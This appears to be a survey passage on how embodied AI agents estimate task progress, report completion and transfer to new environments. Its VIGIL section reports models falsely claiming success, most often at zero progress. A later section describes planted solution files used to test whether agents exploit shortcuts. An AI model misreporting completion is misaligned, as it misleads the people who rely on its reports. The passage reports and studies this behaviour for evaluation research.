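*Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes R²VLM, a model that keeps a similar written record and estimates from video what percentage of a task is complete. Its training data are short clips from ALFRED and from Ego4D, a collection of real first-person videos. For each clip, the model updates its list of finished and remaining steps and gives a new percentage.

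The correct percentage depends mainly on completed steps:

p = 100 × (k + u)/n

Here n is the number of steps, k is the number completed and u is the fraction of the current step's duration that has passed. Halfway through the fourth of six steps, p is 100 × 3.5/6, or about 58%. Every step counts equally, so a long walk to the fridge adds as much to p as a quick press of a button.

A model could learn to raise its estimate whenever the picture changes. To discourage this, the researchers paired some videos with a different task that shares only the first few steps. The correct percentage rises during those steps and then stays level, even as the picture keeps changing. They also rewarded the model during reinforcement learning for reducing its error from one clip to the next. Without that reward, the average error on ALFRED rose from 2.19 to 2.42 percentage points.

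In one example, R²VLM wrote a plan from general knowledge, then revised it to match video of someone washing spinach. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how often such revisions leave a false entry in the record, but they do compare keeping a record with rereading the whole video. On Ego4D, a version trained on full videos became less accurate than the record-keeping version as the videos grew longer. Any errors carried forward in the record therefore reduced accuracy less than the difficulty of processing a long video did.

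The estimates are far more reliable in simulation than on real video. On ALFRED, R²VLM placed the task at the correct step 91.7% of the time and judged whether it was finished with 98.8% accuracy. On Ego4D, the figures were 31.8% and 76.1%. The finishing score weights finished and unfinished moments equally, so a model that always gave the same answer would get 50%. An earlier version trained only on ALFRED scored little better than that on Ego4D, at 53.9%.

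Two further experiments nearly isolate the value of a good progress signal, although both use it in training and neither shows it to the agent during a task. The first builds on the original ALFRED agents, which learned to predict the elapsed fraction of a demonstration as a side task. In familiar rooms, their success rate was 2.1% with this side task and 2.4% without any progress prediction. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the elapsed fraction with R²VLM's estimates, success rose to 3.4%. In unfamiliar rooms, all three versions stayed at or below 0.2%. The 2.1% and 2.4% figures come from the original ALFRED experiments, so differences in the training runs may also have contributed to the increase.

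The second experiment used increases in estimated progress as rewards for another agent. Task completion rose from 42% to 50% with R²VLM's estimates but fell to 37% with estimates from an untrained Qwen2.5-VL model. The agent, tasks and amount of training were the same, so the quality of the estimates probably explains the difference. On the longest tasks, which had five steps, completion stayed at 23% whichever reward the agent received.

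### Progress reports from the controller

The planner in the real-robot test above uses the progress numbers described earlier, which come from the policies that move the arm. The monitor starts the next subtask when the number passes 0.90 and triggers replanning if the number stops rising.

The training target for this number is the fraction of the clip that has elapsed, (t − 1)/(T − 1) for frame t of T. The same kind of clock-based label did not help the ALFRED agents, but here it covers one short movement instead of a whole task. An estimate based only on elapsed time would keep rising after a missed grasp. In the example that *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* describes, the number levelled off and the monitor requested a new plan, so the policy was apparently responding to what it observed.

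In one simulated episode, however, several subtasks ended before the object was in place. The planner detected the mismatch and repeated the failed step. If it had relied on the progress value alone, it would have continued with the object in the wrong place.

This method adds little compute because the policy produces the number along with its movements, without another call to a large model. But the planner still has to determine whether the whole task is finished, using its record of completed subtasks and its current view. R²VLM estimates progress on the whole task, but it has to analyse each new clip.

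It is hard to estimate how much the controller's reports contribute on their own. On the long LIBERO tasks, adding the planner and its interface raised success from 94.8% to 95.6% for one policy and from 96.0% to 97.2% for another. Both policies had already trained on short subtasks like those the planner assigns. The interface includes the planner's instructions and its choice of specialised policy as well as the progress reports, so these small gains can't be credited to the reports alone. Without the subtask training, putting the same policies under a planner lowered their success from about 92% to 80%.

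### What a useful record contains

A progress record can be accurate and still omit what matters for the next decision. *EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with first-person videos of people doing 189 household tasks. The model watches the video up to a certain moment and chooses the next action from four options. The researchers removed or revised questions that a model could answer from the goal and the current frame alone. Accuracy with only those two inputs was 26.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

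For 151 of the questions, the answer depends on a particular earlier event, such as a mistake or another person moving an object. The researchers gave six models extra text about these videos in two stages. A log of completed actions, with times, raised average accuracy by 1.6 points, or two or three questions out of 151. Notes on each event's causes and consequences added another 13.0 points, or about 20 questions. These notes helped more when the event required a change of plan (18.5 points) than when it didn't (8.1 points).

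In the coffee task, the equivalent of the log would record that the agent put the mug in the cabinet. The equivalent of the notes would also record that the mug was dirty when the agent put it away and still needs washing.

This result calls for caution because the log may have repeated actions the models had already recognised in the video, and the cause-and-consequence notes, which people wrote, can come close to giving the answer. The gain shows that this information was useful, but an agent would have to work it out for itself.

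Cai and colleagues also gave 16 models the correct action and asked which past event explained it. Models that identified the event chose the correct next action 33.6% of the time, compared with 34.2% for those that didn't, so recognising the event didn't appear to help them act on it. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was told to consider the lasting effects of past events before choosing, its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 55.0%. The same prompt did not clearly help two smaller Qwen models. All of these tests used single questions about recordings, so the models never faced the results of their own choices.

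### Completing a task without reporting it

To decide when to stop, an agent must judge whether the whole task is finished. Stopping too early leaves the task incomplete, while failing to stop wastes time and may undo the agent's work. Most benchmarks record only whether the goal was met at the end, so they don't distinguish between these errors.

Chen and colleagues designed VIGIL, the evaluation in *Done, But Not Sure*, to separate them. It has 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, split equally among eight task types. Four types test one ability each: clicking on a visible object, walking up to one, finding one that is out of view, and reporting whether something is open or closed, or on or off. The other four combine abilities, such as finding an object and then switching it on. Step limits range from 5 to 40.

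The agents work from images and get no success messages. To end an episode, an agent must submit a report such as "success", "fail" or "open". A program then compares the report with the hidden state of the house. Each episode gets two scores:

- **World completion (W)** is 1 if the final state meets the goal, and 0 otherwise.
- **Benchmark success (B)** is 1 if the final state meets the goal and the agent also ended with a correct report.

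B can never exceed W, and the difference between their averages is the share of episodes in which the agent met the goal but didn't correctly report it. Neither score gives credit for an honest report of failure.

Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B have almost the same W, 40.4% and 39.9%, but their B differs widely, at 37.1% and 17.4%. Doubao met the goal in 404 episodes and correctly reported 371 of them, while InternVL met it in 399 and correctly reported only 174. In 201 of the 225 episodes where InternVL met the goal but didn't correctly report it, it never submitted a report and mostly kept moving around. Doubao met the goal but failed to submit a report in only 17 episodes.

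More than half of InternVL's losses came from tasks that involved clicking on an object or walking up to it. Neither action changes anything in the room, so the image contains no clear sign of completion, such as a lit lamp. This may partly explain InternVL's difficulty, but Doubao lost very few episodes on the same tasks.

The table gives counts out of 1,000 episodes for six of the models. None of them is among the strongest available now.

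| Model | Goal met | Goal met and correctly reported | Goal met, no report | False reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 577 | 564 | 4 | 225 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 404 | 371 | 17 | 353 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 399 | 174 | 201 | 49 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 392 | 189 | 166 | 153 |
| GPT-5.4 | 292 | 247 | 4 | 302 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 252 | 211 | 15 | 650 |

A small gap between W and B can be misleading, because an agent that always claims success will seldom miss a real success. Claude Sonnet 4 rarely failed to report a finished task, but it also claimed success in 650 episodes where the goal wasn't met. InternVL, by contrast, left finished tasks unreported. If it had ended every episode with a claim of success, its B would have risen from 17.4% to 29.1%.

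When agents did report correctly, they usually did so within a step or two of meeting the goal, so slow recognition wasn't the main problem.

### Claims of success at zero progress

Chen and colleagues also measured how much progress an agent had made when it falsely claimed success. Their measure combines conditions such as distance to the target and the state of the relevant object. Across ten models, 65% to 88% of false success reports came at exactly zero progress, meaning the agent had got no closer to the target and had changed nothing that mattered to the task.

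VIGIL offers two explanations for false reports of success. The agent may misjudge the state of the room, or it may use "success" as a default way to end an episode, whatever the evidence. VIGIL records only the agent's behaviour, so it can't distinguish the two. The difference matters because better vision could correct a misjudgement but might not change a default behaviour.

Some errors do look visual. In one episode, Doubao reported that a microwave was open, although it was closed and in view from the start. Other errors come from the answer format. RoboBrain2.5-4B scored zero on all the tasks about an object's state because it answered only "success" or "fail" instead of using labels such as "open".

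The prompt's exact wording seems less important. The standard prompt warns agents not to claim success just because the scene looks right. Without that warning, B changed by at most 4.8 points in any of the 20 open-weight configurations retested.

### Adding reports of failed movements

Some agents might fail to report because they waste their steps on blocked paths. To test this, Chen and colleagues added two yes-or-no signals after each action. One indicated whether an object was too far away to use, and the other whether something had blocked the agent's path. Neither indicated whether the task was complete. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

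| Model | W | B | Episodes without a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.9 | +13.0 | −4.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | +12.1 | +12.6 | −8.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.3 | +12.1 | −15.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +8.0 | +12.1 | −17.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +4.5 | +2.3 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | +4.0 | +1.4 | −5.0 |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | +3.0 | 0.0 | −7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 | +0.9 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +2.6 | +3.0 | −8.8 |
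| InternVL3.5-38B | −0.6 | +1.5 | +0.7 |

The first four models improved greatly on both scores. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models already tended to report when they met the goal, and that the signals helped them meet more goals to report. Qwen3.6-27B gained even more in B than in W. It also repeated far fewer failed interactions, which may have left it enough steps to submit a report.

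The other six gained little in B. A message that the path is blocked can help an agent walk around a table, but it doesn't help the agent recognise that it has arrived. InternVL hit fewer obstacles, yet the gap between its W and B shrank by only about two points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points and it took more steps per episode, but other failures mostly replaced the false reports. The share of its episodes without a report rose by 8.5 points.

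This test is less decisive than it seems for the six weaker models, because their W rose by at most 4.5 points and they had few new successes to report. The stronger evidence is that most of their previously unreported successes remained unreported.

### Removing the success check

A simulator can avoid the problem by telling the agent when the task is finished. *Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) measured how much one agent depended on such a check. In this system, Claude Opus 5.5 directs an animated human body through household tasks such as putting a cushion on a sofa and sitting down. It tries a short movement, examines the result, and keeps or revises the movement.

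After each try, the agent normally sees rendered frames and learns whether the task is complete. It can also request measurements, such as the distance between a hand and a cup. The researchers removed the success check on 20 tasks, both with and without these measurements available.

| Information about each try | With success check | Without success check |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and measurements | 95% | 85% |
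| Frames alone | 85% | 70% |

Without the check, the agent's typical failure was stopping too early, which navigation agents also do in unfamiliar buildings. Measurements seem to have partly made up for the missing check, but the differences are only two or three tasks, and the researchers ran each task once. Apart from any frames or measurements, the agent could always read a text description of where the body and objects were after the last movement it had kept.

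A larger comparison covered all 75 tasks, with measurements available. Removing the check lowered success from 98.7% to 86.7%, a loss of nine tasks. Without the check, the agent declared 72 tasks finished and was right about 65 of them. In the other three episodes, it ran out of language model calls.

Some of the wrong declarations came from overlooking part of the instruction. In one, the agent carried a ball that it was supposed to kick. Others depended on exact limits in the hidden scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues describe an episode in which the body sat on the front edge of a chair, which didn't count as sitting. The check would have shown that the position didn't qualify, but a better view of the chair might not have. The check also ended the episode as soon as the agent kept a movement that completed the task, so agents with the check never had to decide that they were done.

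## What happens in new environments

A robot trained in one set of kitchens will eventually have to work in another, where the mugs look different and no program checks whether it has finished. Relying on text could help or hurt it there, depending on what has changed.

### Two arguments about transfer

The argument for relying on text feedback is that its wording doesn't depend on how a kitchen looks. "PICKUP Mug Success" reads the same whether the mug is white or blue. If an agent's policy ignores the image completely, and a new kitchen differs from the old one only in what the camera shows, the agent receives the same usable inputs. It then chooses the same actions with the same probabilities, so its success rate can't change. The success rate of an agent that uses the image could change, because the agent may not recognise a mug of a different colour.

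The argument against relying on text feedback is that it helps an agent only while it contains the facts the agent needs. In a new environment, the messages may be missing or worded differently, or they may omit a state that hardly ever mattered in training. For example, an agent that treats every mug as clean would be wrong only 1% of the time in training kitchens where one mug in a hundred is dirty, but half the time in a shared office where half the mugs are dirty. The agent would have had almost no reason to look for dirt during training, and its success messages in the office would be the same as before.

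### Five kinds of change

The table shows what to expect from two idealised agents, one that acts only on text and one that acts mainly on its images.

| What changes | Example | Agent that relies on feedback | Agent that relies on vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The mugs have a new shape and colour | Acts as before | May fail to recognise a mug |
| Layout | The mugs are in a drawer instead of a cabinet | Searches in its usual order and loses time | Goes straight to any mug in view, but still has to search closed places |
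| Object states that alter the correct plan | The mug is dirty | Makes coffee in the dirty mug | Washes the mug first |
| Dynamics | The gripper sometimes drops things | Tries again if a message reports the failure, otherwise carries on | Tries again if it can see the failure |
| Feedback interface | Messages disappear, change wording or confirm every command | Loses or misreads its main source of information | Carries on if it can see what its actions did |

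Only a change of appearance clearly favours the agent that relies on feedback, while a change of object states clearly favours the one that relies on vision. The result of a new layout depends partly on the step limit and on how widely the agent searches. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning can reduce how widely agents search in unfamiliar environments. Real agents may also fit neither type. GiGPO-7B, the strongest agent in the LOOKOUT tests, reads only text but mostly ignores reports of failure.

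*Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026) makes a similar division for robots that navigate, separating visual, semantic, spatial and procedural changes. It also removes whole inputs, such as the camera or the depth sensor. Its visual category includes new scenes, camera viewpoints and starting positions, so a failure in that category could have several causes. None of its categories covers the wording of feedback.

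### What an unseen split leaves unchanged

Many benchmarks have an "unseen" split, a set of test tasks in rooms absent from training. In the text version of ALFWorld, these rooms differ very little from the training rooms. The agent sees no images, and the messages follow the same templates in every room. Object placements differ, but Chen and Chen point out that they are similar across scenes, which is why their script can solve every unseen game with a fixed search order. The script also uses one fixed sequence of manipulations for each type of task, so no game can contain an object state that requires a different plan.

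The scores of text agents fit this account. *RoboAgent* (Xu, Zheng and Mu, 2026) collects published results for the two sets of rooms. GiGPO-7B scored 90.8% in familiar rooms and 89.0% in unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o had no ALFWorld training, so both sets were new to it. It scored 78.6% on the first set and 83.6% on the second. The second set may therefore be slightly easier, although chance could explain the five-point gap.

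Success falls more when the dynamics or the interface change within those same unseen rooms. When Chen and Chen made 30% of manipulations fail, the success rate of the smaller agent, GiGPO-1.5B, fell from 79.1% to 67.2%. The decoy lists reduced it even more.

Comparing familiar and unfamiliar rooms is a stronger test when the agent works from images. The original ALFRED agents solved a few percent of tasks in familiar rooms and almost none in unfamiliar ones. All 300 EB-ALFRED tasks take place in rooms from ALFRED's training set, so EB-ALFRED doesn't test agents trained on ALFRED in new rooms.

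### A two-by-two test

A researcher can test whether feedback protects an agent's performance in new scenes by running the agent in familiar and new scenes, with and without feedback. The numbers below are invented and assume 100 tasks per success rate.

| Agent | Scenes | Feedback present | Feedback withheld | Loss without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
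| A | New | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| B | Familiar | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| B | New | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The interaction is the loss from removing feedback in new scenes minus the same loss in familiar ones. For agent A it is 30 − 10 = 20 points, so feedback matters more in new scenes. When this agent moves to new scenes, its performance drops by 20 points with feedback and 40 without. We would expect this pattern if the agent recognises fewer objects in new scenes and the feedback messages make up for some of its mistakes.

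Feedback improved agent B's score by 40 points in familiar scenes but only 10 in new ones, so the interaction is 10 − 40 = −30 points. Agent B may have learned a rule that combines the feedback messages with a regular feature of the training rooms, such as clean mugs.

An agent can depend heavily on feedback and still have an interaction of zero if removing feedback lowers its score by the same amount, such as 40 points, in both kinds of scene.

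The interaction is also noisy because it combines four success rates. If the four sets of results are independent, its standard error for agent A is about 9 points, so an interaction of 20 is just over two standard errors from zero. Very low scores can also distort it, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time in new scenes can't lose more than 10 points there, however much it depends on feedback.

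Even a large interaction leaves several questions open. New scenes usually differ in more than one of the five ways, so the researcher would have to change textures, placements, object states and dynamics separately to find the cause. The test never removes the image, so agent A's remaining 30% might come from its camera or from its action list and history. As in any ablation, the unfamiliar prompt may itself cause some of the loss. The test also doesn't show that reliance on feedback caused the loss in new scenes. To show that, the researcher would have to train copies of the same agent with and without feedback and compare them in the same new scenes.

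### RoboAgent in a new simulator

RoboAgent is a household agent built on a VLM with 3 billion parameters. The model acts as a scheduler that calls several modules, each of which is the same model with a different prompt. For example, one module looks for a named object in the image, and another summarises what the last actions achieved. Xu and colleagues trained it only on ALFRED tasks.

It succeeded on 67.0% of tasks in EB-ALFRED but only 22.3% in EB-Habitat, which uses a different simulator. Two other models trained on ALFRED also did poorly in EB-Habitat, at 20.0% and 22.0%. GPT-4o, which wasn't trained on either environment, did slightly better in EB-Habitat (59.0%) than in EB-ALFRED, so EB-Habitat isn't harder in general.

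Xu and colleagues mainly blame the images, which are less realistic in EB-Habitat than in ALFRED and show many kinds of object that RoboAgent had never seen. The modules that read images became less accurate, so the researchers made the agent depend less on its camera. They switched off the module that describes the scene and stopped giving images to the module that summarises results. If the task named an object from EB-Habitat's list, the agent assumed that the object was in view. It might then try to grasp an apple that it couldn't see, which wastes a step but does no other harm. The 22.3% includes these changes, so replacing unfamiliar images with text and trial and error was not enough to close the gap with GPT-4o.

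Vision probably explains only part of the difficulty, because RoboAgent also struggled on LoTa-WAH, an unfamiliar text-only benchmark based on the VirtualHome simulator. The agent receives a list of the kinds of object in the home at the start, and after that is told only whether each action succeeded. RoboAgent completed 22.1% of the subgoals, compared with 37.4% for GPT-4. New action names, objects and types of task can evidently cause problems too.

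Within ALFWorld, agents did much better from text than from images. RoboAgent solved 77.6% of tasks from images. With no further training, it solved 92.1% from text in familiar rooms and 94.0% in unfamiliar ones. The gap was larger for GPT-4o, which solved 24.0% from images and about 80% from text. Xu and colleagues conclude that recognising objects and their properties is still a major limit on planning. They examined RoboAgent's failures by hand and attributed about 43% of those in the visual version to object recognition.

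However, the text version also describes the result of each action in a sentence, whereas RoboAgent's visual version gets only a yes-or-no signal. Some of the 16-point difference may therefore come from better feedback.

### New names for the same actions

A new environment may also use different words for actions. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by renaming the actions in text environments without changing the tasks or what the actions do. One version used synonyms, and the other used meaningless names, though the prompt still described what each action does. They compared four models before and after fine-tuning on recorded demonstrations that used the original names. The table gives ALFWorld scores before training, then after.

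| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 7.5 / 30.5 | 7.0 / 10.5 | 5.0 / 4.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 22.5 / 46.0 | 25.0 / 31.5 | 27.0 / 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 / 51.0 | 47.0 / 36.5 | 52.0 / 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5 / 55.0 | 49.0 / 44.0 | 45.0 / 36.0 |

Training helped every model with the original names, but with meaningless names, all four trained models did worse than their untrained versions, though the difference was negligible for the smallest model. The untrained models could mostly follow the new descriptions, so the renaming had not made the tasks much harder.

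When actions were renamed, trained agents sometimes kept trying to use the old names. This fits the LOOKOUT finding that trained agents often ignore reports of failure. But the experiment did not change the feedback, so it is only indirect evidence about how agents respond to reworded messages. An agent that has always read "Nothing happens" after a failure might not react to "The drawer did not open", or it might understand the new message.

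If the feedback messages disappear, an agent has to judge the result of each action itself. All the models that Wang and colleagues tested without them in VisGym did worse on average. Training may reduce the problem. In *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026), an ALFRED agent trained to understand its surroundings recovered from failed actions by sampling alternatives. It did at least as well this way as when the simulator's messages guided its recovery.

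### A step command that always reports success

*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied navigation agents whose action feedback doesn't show whether they moved. The agents have two commands. "Observe" returns a camera image. "Step" carries out a series of small movements and reports how many it executed, but this number matches the number requested even if a wall stopped the robot. The agents have no map, position or collision signal, so they can detect a blocked movement only by requesting a new image and comparing it with the previous one.

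An agent with good vision can evidently manage with very poor feedback. On 100 episodes of R2R-CE, in which an agent follows written directions through a simulated building, the best agents came fairly close to a human tester who scored 94% with the same interface. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 83.0% success over three runs and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 82.3%. The researchers gave the models no navigation training, though they couldn't check whether the developers had.

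In one of the runs, Opus 5.5 failed 18 episodes. Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures by their main cause.

| Main cause | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Chose the wrong object or route | 7 |
| Took roughly the right route but stopped in the wrong place | 5 |
| Searched ever more widely instead of reconsidering an earlier choice | 4 |
| Got stuck on an obstacle | 2 |

The robot was blocked without warning in 10 of the 18 episodes, but this directly caused failure in only two. In one, an obstruction held the robot at an open doorway, and the same view kept recurring between steps 87 and 191 while the interface reported every forward movement as executed. In the other, the agent pushed against a closed glass door and a sofa for 150 movements. In both cases, the images contained evidence that the robot was blocked, but the agent took far too long to act on it.

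In all 18 episodes, the agent chose to stop before reaching the limit of 500 movements, and in seven it stopped within the first 100. In its closing messages, it wrote 15 times that it couldn't confirm its arrival, twice that it had not reached the goal, and once that it had succeeded. So it rarely made the confident false claims that were common in VIGIL, but it still stopped when it had plenty of movements left to check. Its doubts would be a useful warning only if they were less common in successful episodes, which can't be determined from failures alone.

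The analysis is also limited because another instance of Opus 5.5 diagnosed the failures from the logs and images, and no human independently checked its diagnoses. The analysis leaves out the 82 episodes that Opus 5.5 completed, in which it may have noticed and escaped many obstacles.

A separate experiment supports the view that missing motion signals explain few of the failures. Tools that estimate position and build a map from camera and depth images hardly changed Opus 5.5's success rate, which went from 82.3% to 82.7%. The rate rose to 88.0% when the agent could also choose to move between suggested waypoints, but the waypoints alone raised it to 85.7%.

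Uninformative confirmations also caused problems on a real four-legged robot. "Step" reported the turn the agent had requested, so when the robot turned less than that, the agent could continue in the wrong direction. In some doorways, the agent turned too early and wedged the robot's rear, which extends behind the camera. Using the image better would not have fully solved this, because the robot's body was out of view.

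### Solutions that agents saw and ignored

Information in a new environment helps only if the agent reacts to it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete task solutions where agents were likely to find them. In two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, it was a command whose documentation stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". These agents operate computers through text, so poor vision can't explain the results.

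| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it tried to use the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

The ranges cover three models, all much weaker than the best current ones. In the most extreme case, GLM-4.7 in AppWorld, the command appeared in every run, but the model called it in only 0.3% of them.

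An agent might ignore a solution because it suspects a trap. To check this, the researchers had another model read what the agents wrote after seeing a solution and not using it, and it found no cases of suspicion. In over 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agents didn't mention the solution. However, written reasoning is an incomplete record, and a model trained not to cheat might ignore an answer file without explaining why.

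The agents could use the solutions when prompted. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b, another of the three models, used the file in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when it was asked, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and to 95% when it was instructed to run the file. More reasoning also helped. At its lowest reasoning setting, the same model used the file in only 11% of runs.

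Training on a narrow set of tasks may make the problem worse. A model fine-tuned on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of them, compared with 34.5% for one fine-tuned on a broader set of command-line tasks, but it called the solution command less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). Engländer and colleagues suggest that in expert demonstrations the environment never contradicts the plan, so a model learns to look for the information it expects and overlook the rest. If household agents learn in the same way, one might read a note on a cupboard that the mugs have moved and still look for them there. This is an inference from computer tasks, and nobody seems to have tested it with household agents.

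### Direct evidence that reliance affects transfer

No published study seems to have tested whether reliance on feedback predicts how well household agents transfer to new environments. Such a study would have to measure reliance in several agents, move them all to the same new environments, and check whether the most reliant agents lost the most performance. The closest experiment involves robot arms and a different non-visual input.

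Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0 to pick up a pen and put it in a holder on a table 80 cm high. The policy normally receives camera images and the arm's position. The researchers then changed the table's height and ran 30 trials for each condition.

| Inputs | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and arm position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
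| The same, with the reported position shifted to match the new table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The same, trained with random errors in the reported height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Images only | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Images only, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The standard policy succeeded in every trial at the training table height and failed every trial at the other heights. Shifting the arm position reported to the policy restored its perfect success rate, although the images still showed the table at the new height. This counterfactual edit shows that the position input caused the failures. Across several tasks, policies that used only images averaged 85% success at new heights and 64% after horizontal shifts, compared with 0% and 6% for policies that also received the arm's position.

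These policies needed a good view of the whole task. At 90 cm, they succeeded 17 times with the ordinary wrist camera and 29 times with the wide-angle ones. The policies also predicted movements relative to the hand's current position, so they didn't need to know its absolute height. In other setups, removing the robot's state can greatly harm performance, as it did for the small LIBERO policy described earlier.

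The result shows that reliance on a non-visual input can prevent transfer, but it doesn't apply directly to text feedback, because the arm's position changes with the table's height and a message like "PICKUP Pen Success" does not. The text equivalent would be a message that should be followed by a different action in the new environment, such as a success message for picking up a mug that now needs washing.

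The evidence on progress indicators is mixed. *Self-Monitoring Navigation Agent via Auxiliary Progress Estimation* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a navigation agent that estimates its progress through the instructions. It beat the previous best agent by 8 percentage points on a test set of unfamiliar buildings. *Progress-Think* (2025) also reports gains in unfamiliar buildings when an agent reasons about its progress, and tests it on a second set of instructions. Both systems base their estimates on what the agent sees and add other components, so their results support vision-based progress tracking more than reliance on a supplied indicator.

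An agent's sense of progress can also run ahead of the truth in an unfamiliar building. Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Verify then Steer*, call this progress hallucination. They divided each navigation instruction into K steps and measured the share of attention pⱼ that the model gave to step j just before choosing a movement. They then computed its average position in the instruction:

μ = Σⱼ pⱼ (j − 1)/(K − 1)

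μ is 0 when all the attention is on the first step and 1 when it is all on the last. In 100 failed R2R-CE episodes in buildings not seen during training, μ often approached 1 while the agent was still far from the goal. When μ was at least 0.95, the agent had covered an average of 18% of the initial distance to the goal in failed episodes, compared with 80% in successful ones.

In this case the agent was using its images and misreading them. Hou and colleagues replaced recent images, taken after the agent had left the route, with plain grey ones, and μ fell in over 91% of cases. They conclude that the agent had taken the wrong rooms as signs of progress. But grey images also remove the evidence that the agent has moved, so the same replacement might lower μ on a correct route too. Attention is also an uncertain guide to what a model uses. Hou and colleagues analysed these failures only in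 unfamiliar buildings, so their results don't show whether progress hallucination is less common in familiar ones.

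## Training and designing agents that use the image

Developers can encourage an agent to use its camera by changing the information it receives or how it learns. It makes sense to change the information first, because an agent that can succeed using text alone is less likely to learn to use the image.

### Changing what the agent is told

ALFWorld's action list reveals where objects are, but Chen and Chen's trained agents solved no games without it, partly because they lost the exact names of the actions. A list that stays the same at every step avoids both problems. It includes every action the agent could name, even taking a bowl from a cabinet that has no bowl, so it gives the wording without revealing where objects are. But such a list is long. With 20 objects and 30 places to put them, the "take" actions alone need 600 entries. General patterns such as "take (object) from (receptacle)"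 are shorter, but the agent then has to get the names right by itself.

Feedback should contain only information that the task requires and that the agent will still receive after deployment. A simulator can therefore report that the gripper closed on nothing, but it should not report that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can wash it.

Removing more than that can reduce performance. In AsgardBench and VIGIL, some agents with cameras succeeded much more often when they also received simple reports about their actions, so an agent that loses these reports may do worse even if it examines the image more carefully.

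Training also needs tasks in which only the image shows the correct branch and the environment accepts the wrong one. How often each branch occurs limits how much an agent can gain by looking. If one mug in ten is dirty, an agent that always assumes the mug is clean is right 90% of the time, so looking can improve its accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If half the mugs are dirty, looking can improve it by up to 50.

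The even split can make an agent with poor vision choose wrongly more often. Suppose the agent judges mugs correctly 80% of the time, whether they are clean or dirty. In training, following the image gives the right branch 80% of the time and ignoring it only 50%, so the agent learns to follow it. In a kitchen where one mug in ten is dirty, following the image is still right 80% of the time, but ignoring it would be right 90% of the time. Following the image may still be better if using a dirty mug is worse than washing a clean one. The agent that follows the image uses a dirty mug in only 2% of cases, compared with 10% for the agent that ignores it, though it also washes a clean mug in 18%.

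### Withholding or falsifying messages during training

A developer can also keep the feedback but make it unavailable in some training episodes. The information bound from earlier shows why this might help. Suppose that 20% of pickups fail and the image shows whether the last one worked. While an accurate message reports the same fact, the image can't lower the training loss. If the message is missing from a share d of these steps, the image can lower the average loss by up to

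d × H(s|T)

where s is the result of the pickup and T is the remaining text. If T gives no clue about the result, H(s|T) is 0.72 bits, and withholding half the messages makes the image worth up to 0.36 bits per step.

Making some messages false during training has a similar effect to withholding them. If half of all pickups fail and the message is wrong 10% of the time, it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the pickup succeeded, which the image could remove. However, the agent learns to distrust messages that may be accurate after training. Withholding messages avoids this because every message the agent receives is true.

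The robot-arm experiment with tables of different heights is a close parallel. Training with random errors in the arm's reported height helped the policy at new heights, but removing the arm's position altogether helped more.

### Rewarding accurate descriptions

Another approach is to reward the agent for saying what it sees. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on five visual tasks: Sokoban, FrozenLake, finding objects in simulated rooms, controlling a robot arm, and writing code that reproduces a picture. Before each action, the model had to describe the current state, reason about what to do, and predict the next state. Its reward at step t was

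rₜ = 0.5 D(ŝₜ, sₜ) + 0.5 D(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁) + format reward + task reward

sₜ is the true state according to the simulator, ŝₜ is the model's description of it, and ŝₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction of the next state. D measures how well a description or prediction matches the true state, from 0 to 1. An agent that describes a Sokoban board correctly but predicts the wrong position for the box earns 0.5 from the first two terms. The agent earns the format reward for using the required structure.

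A second language model computes D by comparing the agent's text with the simulator's record, or it extracts positions from the text so that a program can make the comparison. Wang and colleagues first tried CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, but it was not sensitive enough to small differences in position. They also changed training to estimate how good each turn was before distributing that credit over the words in the turn.

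The table shows average scores over the five tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 0.28 |
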